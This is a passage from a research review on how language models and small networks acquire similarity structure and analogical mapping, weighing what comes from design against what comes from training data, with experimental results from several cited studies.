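The attention head copied information about the item to the position of f, and the network added it to the representation of f. This works only if the vector difference between an item and its counterpart is nearly the same for every item, as in a word-vector parallelogram.

The model learned the analogy only when the relations between items were distinctive. It succeeded with 10,000 possible relations but failed with 100. Each category has 90 ordered pairs of items. With 100 randomly assigned relations, more than half the pairs share their relation with another pair in the category, compared with about 1% when there are 10,000. The smaller set of relations therefore gives much less information about which items correspond.

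The standard set-up also helped the model a great deal. It held out 10% of the counterparts, so the model saw nine of the ten and had to find the last. The model could in principle have used elimination, although its failure with 100 relations suggests that it did not rely on that alone. The researchers found a similar alignment in Gemma 2 models when a prompt defined both categories. Items moved closer to their counterparts in the later layers as the correct answer became more probable, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether the first change caused the second.

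*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies a simpler kind of inference. A model learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. The researchers then test whether it predicts that a chair is furniture too. In their simplified transformer, learning the shared use gives "chair" and "sofa" nearly parallel representations. Anything the output layer then learns about sofas therefore also applies to chairs, as a new fact about the canary spread to the salmon in the earlier example.

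Xu and colleagues prove that the order of training matters. If the model learns about furniture before it learns that the two items have the same use, the items' representations stay almost at right angles in the part of the model that is no longer training, and the inference fails. The researchers then fine-tune three pretrained models on the same facts in different orders.

| Correct inferences (%) | All facts together | Shared use first | Shared use completed last |
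|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 73 | 86 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 85 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 84 | 75 | 34 |

Learning the shared use last gave the worst result in all three models. The pretrained models may already have learned that chairs are furniture, which could explain why they succeeded fairly often even in that order. The link to geometry is weaker in the largest model, where the expected differences in similarity were clear only in the strongest 20% of certain activations.

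In the first section's terms, the chair and the sofa have surface similarity because they share an attribute. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition also covers relational analogies if one treats each pair of items as a single object, but their experiments do not test this. Their work therefore better explains how learned similarity supports ordinary generalisation than how a model matches relations.

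### Structured mapping or familiar relations

Much of this evidence fits two explanations. Training may produce a procedure that assigns roles and matches them across situations, or the model may identify a relation that is common in its training text, such as "author of", and reuse it. The results for *Persuasion* and *1984* do not distinguish between these explanations. Lee and colleagues excluded cases in which *1984* alone produced the answer, but the model could still have used the first pair to select a stored "author of" relation.

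Altered alphabets distinguish the two explanations better, because the familiar order and the order in the prompt can give different answers. In the earlier example, "q r s u" would suggest that the model reused the familiar order, while "q r s b" would suggest a mapping based on the new alphabet. The drop in accuracy suggests that the older GPT models relied partly on familiar relations. Yang and colleagues' random words provide evidence for mapping, since no stored fact links "pen" with "cat". But repetition is common in text, so Llama could have learned the roles for this relation without being able to do the same for others.

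In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) controlled the training data so that the two explanations predicted different answers. They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In one version, half the words appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B, so a model could recognise an ABA pattern from its third word alone. For the test, they swapped the two sets, so this shortcut gave the wrong rule.

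With a vocabulary of 100 words, models trained on words with fixed roles solved ordinary problems but failed those in which the roles were swapped. Models trained on words that could take either role did well. With larger vocabularies, models passed the swapped test even when every training word had a fixed role.

Li and Webb also looked for the mechanism directly. They subtracted the average activation for one role from the third word's activation and added the average for the other role. They then measured the flip rate, which is how often the model switched to the other rule's answer.

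| Change to the training data | Flip rate before (%) | Flip rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From 200 to 100,000 examples | About 0 | 100 |
| From 50 to 500 words | 0 | Almost 100 |
| From 2 to 10 rules, with 100 words | 5 | 95 |
| From words in either role to words in one role only | 98 | About 0 |

Changing the architecture had much less effect. The flip rate stayed at 100% when the researchers removed some of the weight sharing between positions, or made the model use the same vectors for searching and retrieving. It was about 90% when they replaced the inner product in attention with a small network. Even a network with no attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. By the test in the first section, these models learned to use abstract roles, because that use depended on the data and not on the parts of the design that the researchers changed.

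The same transformer can thus learn either a shortcut or a role-based procedure, depending on how varied its training examples are. Some models learned one after the other. With 50 or 100 words, they first solved the task with a low flip rate, which rose sharply only after much more training.

It is less clear how far this applies to large language models. Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like Llama's, but applied the rule differently from Llama's other two groups of heads. Webb is also an author of both studies of abstract roles and of the original claim about GPT-3, so independent replication would be useful. Both studies used rules about which words are the same. SME, by contrast, matched temperature with pressure rather than diameter because a causal relation connected pressure to the flow of water. None of these experiments intervened on a language model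 while it mapped a system of connected relations like this.

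## Cases that do not divide into supplied and learned

Li and Webb changed the training data and the design separately, so they could conclude that their transformers had learned to use abstract roles. This test is harder to apply when a prompt changes the representations after training, or when a designer writes the training data to convey a preference. It is also harder when the structure appears in neither the design nor any single example, or when the data record how people already think.

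### A prompt that rearranges the representations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), gave Llama 3.1 8B long prompts made of ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand". They had placed the words at random on made-up graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The graphs were a 4 × 4 grid, a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30. For the grid, the prompt recorded a random walk between neighbouring words. For the ring, it listed random pairs of neighbours.

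The researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens. With a long enough prompt, the two strongest principal components of these averages showed the grid or the ring. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, but at layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as in the graph. The Dirichlet energy, which is the sum of the squared distances between linked words, fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

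The prompt length needed depended on the graph. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and on square grids the turning point grew as a power of the grid's size. If the model had been copying neighbours from earlier in the prompt, accuracy would instead have followed the chance that a word had already appeared, which after l words from a set of n is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ. For a set of 25 words, this chance has no slow phase at the start and passes 90% at the 57th word.

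The researchers also put the seven days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The calendar circle stayed in the two strongest components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still predicted the new neighbours well once the prompt was long enough. But the new ring may not come entirely from the prompt. Under the wave theory in the section on text statistics, the calendar circle should come with a weaker circle that goes round twice a week. Days three apart are neighbours on that circle. If the shuffled order happened to put days three apart next to each other, the weaker circle would look like the new ring even without a prompt.

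In these experiments, only the prompt varied, while the design, training data and weights stayed fixed. A prompt is not a design choice or training data under the definitions, so the new layout is neither supplied nor learned. Under wider definitions, the model learned the grid if prompts count as data, and the researchers also supplied it if any human choice counts as design, because they decided which words were neighbours. An attribution therefore has to specify a stage. The researchers wrote the layout by hand in the prompt, but the model's ability to adopt it came from earlier training and design.

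*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rearrangements in four open models, but the models made little use of them. The models usually named a valid neighbour when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, even though the layout had formed about equally well. In another test, the prompt added examples of a rule such as "go two words down". On the 4 × 4 grid, the models applied the rule correctly about 40% of the time, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. Finding where a similarity structure came from therefore does not show that it affects the model's answers.

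### A prior delivered as training data

A designer can also turn a preference into training data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wanted a network that could learn an artificial language from a few examples. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB. To learn it, the network has to treat new strings that follow the rule as similar to those it has seen. Their method has three steps:

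1. Write a prior, which gives each possible language a probability before any evidence. This one favours languages with short definitions, built from operations such as "one or more copies of".
2. Draw many languages from the prior, and strings from each language.
3. For each language, train a copy of the network on some of the strings and test it on others. Then adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better.

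The researchers then tested the network on 56 languages it had not seen. It learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program that searches for rules directly. A network with the same architecture but ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applies the same approach to learning concepts.

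The two networks differed only in their starting weights. They had the same architecture and learned each new language from the same examples by the same procedure. The bias is supplied if "training" means only learning the new language, because the starting weights are then a design choice, but it is learned if training also includes the earlier rounds, because the sampled languages are then data.

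The test can still show whether the designer's preference reached the network. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, kept the method but changed the preference. Training first on a mix of languages that did not favour simple ones helped just as much. A single well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the LSTM that McCoy and Griffiths had used with a GRU, a similar type of network that is worse at counting. They concluded that early training gives the network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity.

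*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) points out that McCoy and Griffiths trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes. With longer training, the network overfitted. The original score was also based on only the 25 most frequent strings. For the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, a network trained on 1,000 examples had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's. The longest training string had 16, so the network had generalised beyond its examples but, unlike the Bayesian program, had not learned the rule.

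Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks describe cognition at different levels. On this view, a prior could describe how a network generalises even if the network does not store it. But this network's failure on longer strings means the designers' prior does not describe it well. The designers did supply a bias, but it probably differs from the prior they specified.

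### Global geometry from single links

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a graph in which many separate paths lead out from a central node. Each training example was a single link, with one node as the input and a neighbouring node as the answer. The first and last nodes of a path never appeared in the same example, yet their vectors became more similar to each other than to the vectors of nodes on other paths. An earlier method, *DeepWalk* (2014), trained on whole walks through a graph as if they were sentences, so its data did put more distant nodes in the same context.

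This geometry makes it easy to find which first step from the centre leads to a given end node, which would normally require tracing the path back link by link. Because the vectors are arranged by path, the network can choose the first node most similar to the end node. The researchers also trained networks to find the first step for 75% of the paths. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the networks found it for the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy.

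The networks could have learned the links without such geometry by giving each node an arbitrary vector and storing the links in a separate table of weights. The researchers tested four possible reasons why the networks did not do this.

| Possible reason | Result |
|---|---|
| The task rewards long-range relations | The geometry also appeared with training on single links alone |
| The network cannot store a table | On small graphs, it stored one when the researchers froze the node vectors |
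| Training takes longer to find a table | On a small graph, the table took 2 training steps and the geometry about 100 |
| The geometry is more compact | For graphs with about as many links as nodes, a table is at most twice as complex |

The partial explanation comes from a two-layer network that scores each pair of nodes by the inner product of their vectors, so it has nowhere to store a separate table. Its vectors end up containing only the patterns that vary most slowly over the graph, in which linked nodes have similar values. These patterns carry long-range information because they dominate when one follows many links. In a ring of eight nodes, each linked to itself and its two neighbours, the pattern that completes one cycle around the ring has a strength of 2.41, and the pattern that completes two has a strength of 1. Following four links raises these strengths to the fourth power,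 which gives about 34 and 1.

The vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes, so the network had enough room to keep the faster patterns. If V is the matrix of node vectors, each small training step changes V in proportion to CV, where C is a matrix that also changes during training. In the experiments, the faster patterns faded from V and the slow ones faded from C, until CV was close to zero and V stopped changing. The researchers have only a partial proof that this must happen.

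They also can't explain why deeper networks, which have room for a table, still learn the geometry. The vectors were less orderly in transformers than in the two-layer network, and the researchers conjecture that transformers mix the geometry with a table. All the experiments used artificial graphs and small or medium-sized networks, so the result may not extend to facts in ordinary text.

By the definitions, the geometry is both supplied and learned. It is supplied because different links would give a different geometry, and learned because freezing the vectors prevents it from forming even though the links are unchanged. This classification does not explain why training favours the geometry over a table, when no example labels the two ends of a path as alike and no designer asked for the geometry.

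### Text as a record of human similarity

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who already treat some things as alike. Karkada and colleagues point out that language models arrange hues in a colour wheel despite learning only from text. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people see the two colours as similar, which is why the wheel closes. Such a model could get this similarity only from the way people use colour words, so it learns a similarity that people already perceive.

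Research on how languages change supports a stronger version of this view. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes earlier Bayesian models in which each generation learned a language from examples produced by the previous one. After many generations, the learners' prior alone determined how common each language was, regardless of the original examples.

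Suppose there are two languages, and learners give the first a prior probability of 0.7. Each learner hears one utterance from a speaker in the previous generation, which is typical of the speaker's language 80% of the time, and adopts each language with the probability given by Bayes' rule. If everyone starts with the second language, the share who speak the first is 48% after one generation, 63% after two and 69% after four, and it settles at 70%, the same as the prior. If real languages changed in this way, a model trained on text would be learning the biases of earlier human learners.

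But the speakers in this example have no reason to make their language fit the world, whereas real speakers need to describe things accurately. Real speakers also rarely write to record which things are similar. The people whose sentences make January similar to February in a network were mostly writing about things such as skiing and the weather. By the definitions, that similarity is learned, since text with different seasonal patterns would produce a different one. The similarity that Muttenthaler and colleagues added came instead from people whom researchers had asked to compare pictures.

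Both views can be right, because one is about how the network got the structure and the other about how the text got it. One could apply the same test a step earlier, changing the writers while keeping the world fixed, or the reverse, to separate the writers' contribution from the world's. Months would probably still form a circle with different writers, because the seasons affect when people ski. The colour wheel might change if the writers had different colour vision, and the kinks in the curve of years at the world wars might shrink if Wikipedia's editors had other interests. "Second-hand" therefore describes the colour wheel and the kinks better than the circle of months.

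### Shares instead of labels

Many features depend on both design and data, so one could estimate how much each contributes instead of labeling the feature supplied or learned. An experimenter would train networks with every combination of several designs and several datasets, measure the same feature of the similarity structure in each network, and divide the variance into three parts. These are the effect of the design alone, the effect of the data alone, and the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the data depends on the design. Repeating each combination with different random initial weights would add a fourth part, for chance.

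The forager's small network, from the section on designers' choices, shows how these shares can mislead. The feature here is s₁ − s₂, how much more size counts than colour after training.

| | Labels depend on size | Labels depend on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Large starting value (s₀ = 10) | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Small starting value (s₀ = 0.1) | 1.90 | −1.90 |

Each design averages 0 over the two sets of labels, so the design's share is 0%. The data's share is 60% and the interaction's is 40%. Yet the design determines whether the labels have a large effect or almost none. The shares also depend on which designs the experimenter includes. Replacing the starting value of 10 with 0.2 raises the data's share to over 99%, although the network that starts at 0.1 is unchanged.

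Similar interactions occur outside this toy example. In Karkada and colleagues' word vectors, the effect of erasing the entries between months should depend on the vector length, which a designer chooses.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found an even clearer case in which some networks placed neighbouring nodes far apart and nodes two links apart close together, so the graph zigzagged through the space. On a ring of eight nodes without self-links (links from nodes to themselves), the pattern that alternates between neighbours has a strength of −2, which is larger in magnitude than the 1.41 of the pattern that goes round once. Self-links add 1 to every strength, changing these values to −1 and 2.41. A two-layer network that uses the same vectors for inputs and outputs cannot represent patterns with negative strengths, so it cannot produce this zigzag.

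| | Data without self-links | Data with self-links |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, same vectors for inputs and outputs | No zigzag | No zigzag |
| Separate output vectors, or more layers | Zigzag in some networks | Usually no zigzag |

If the lower-left network zigzags and the other three do not, the design, the data and their interaction each have a one-third share. But the zigzag requires both a design that can represent it and data without self-links, so it cannot be divided into a part from the design and a part from the data. For someone who wants to remove the zigzag, the table is more useful than the shares because it shows that changing either the design or the data would be enough.
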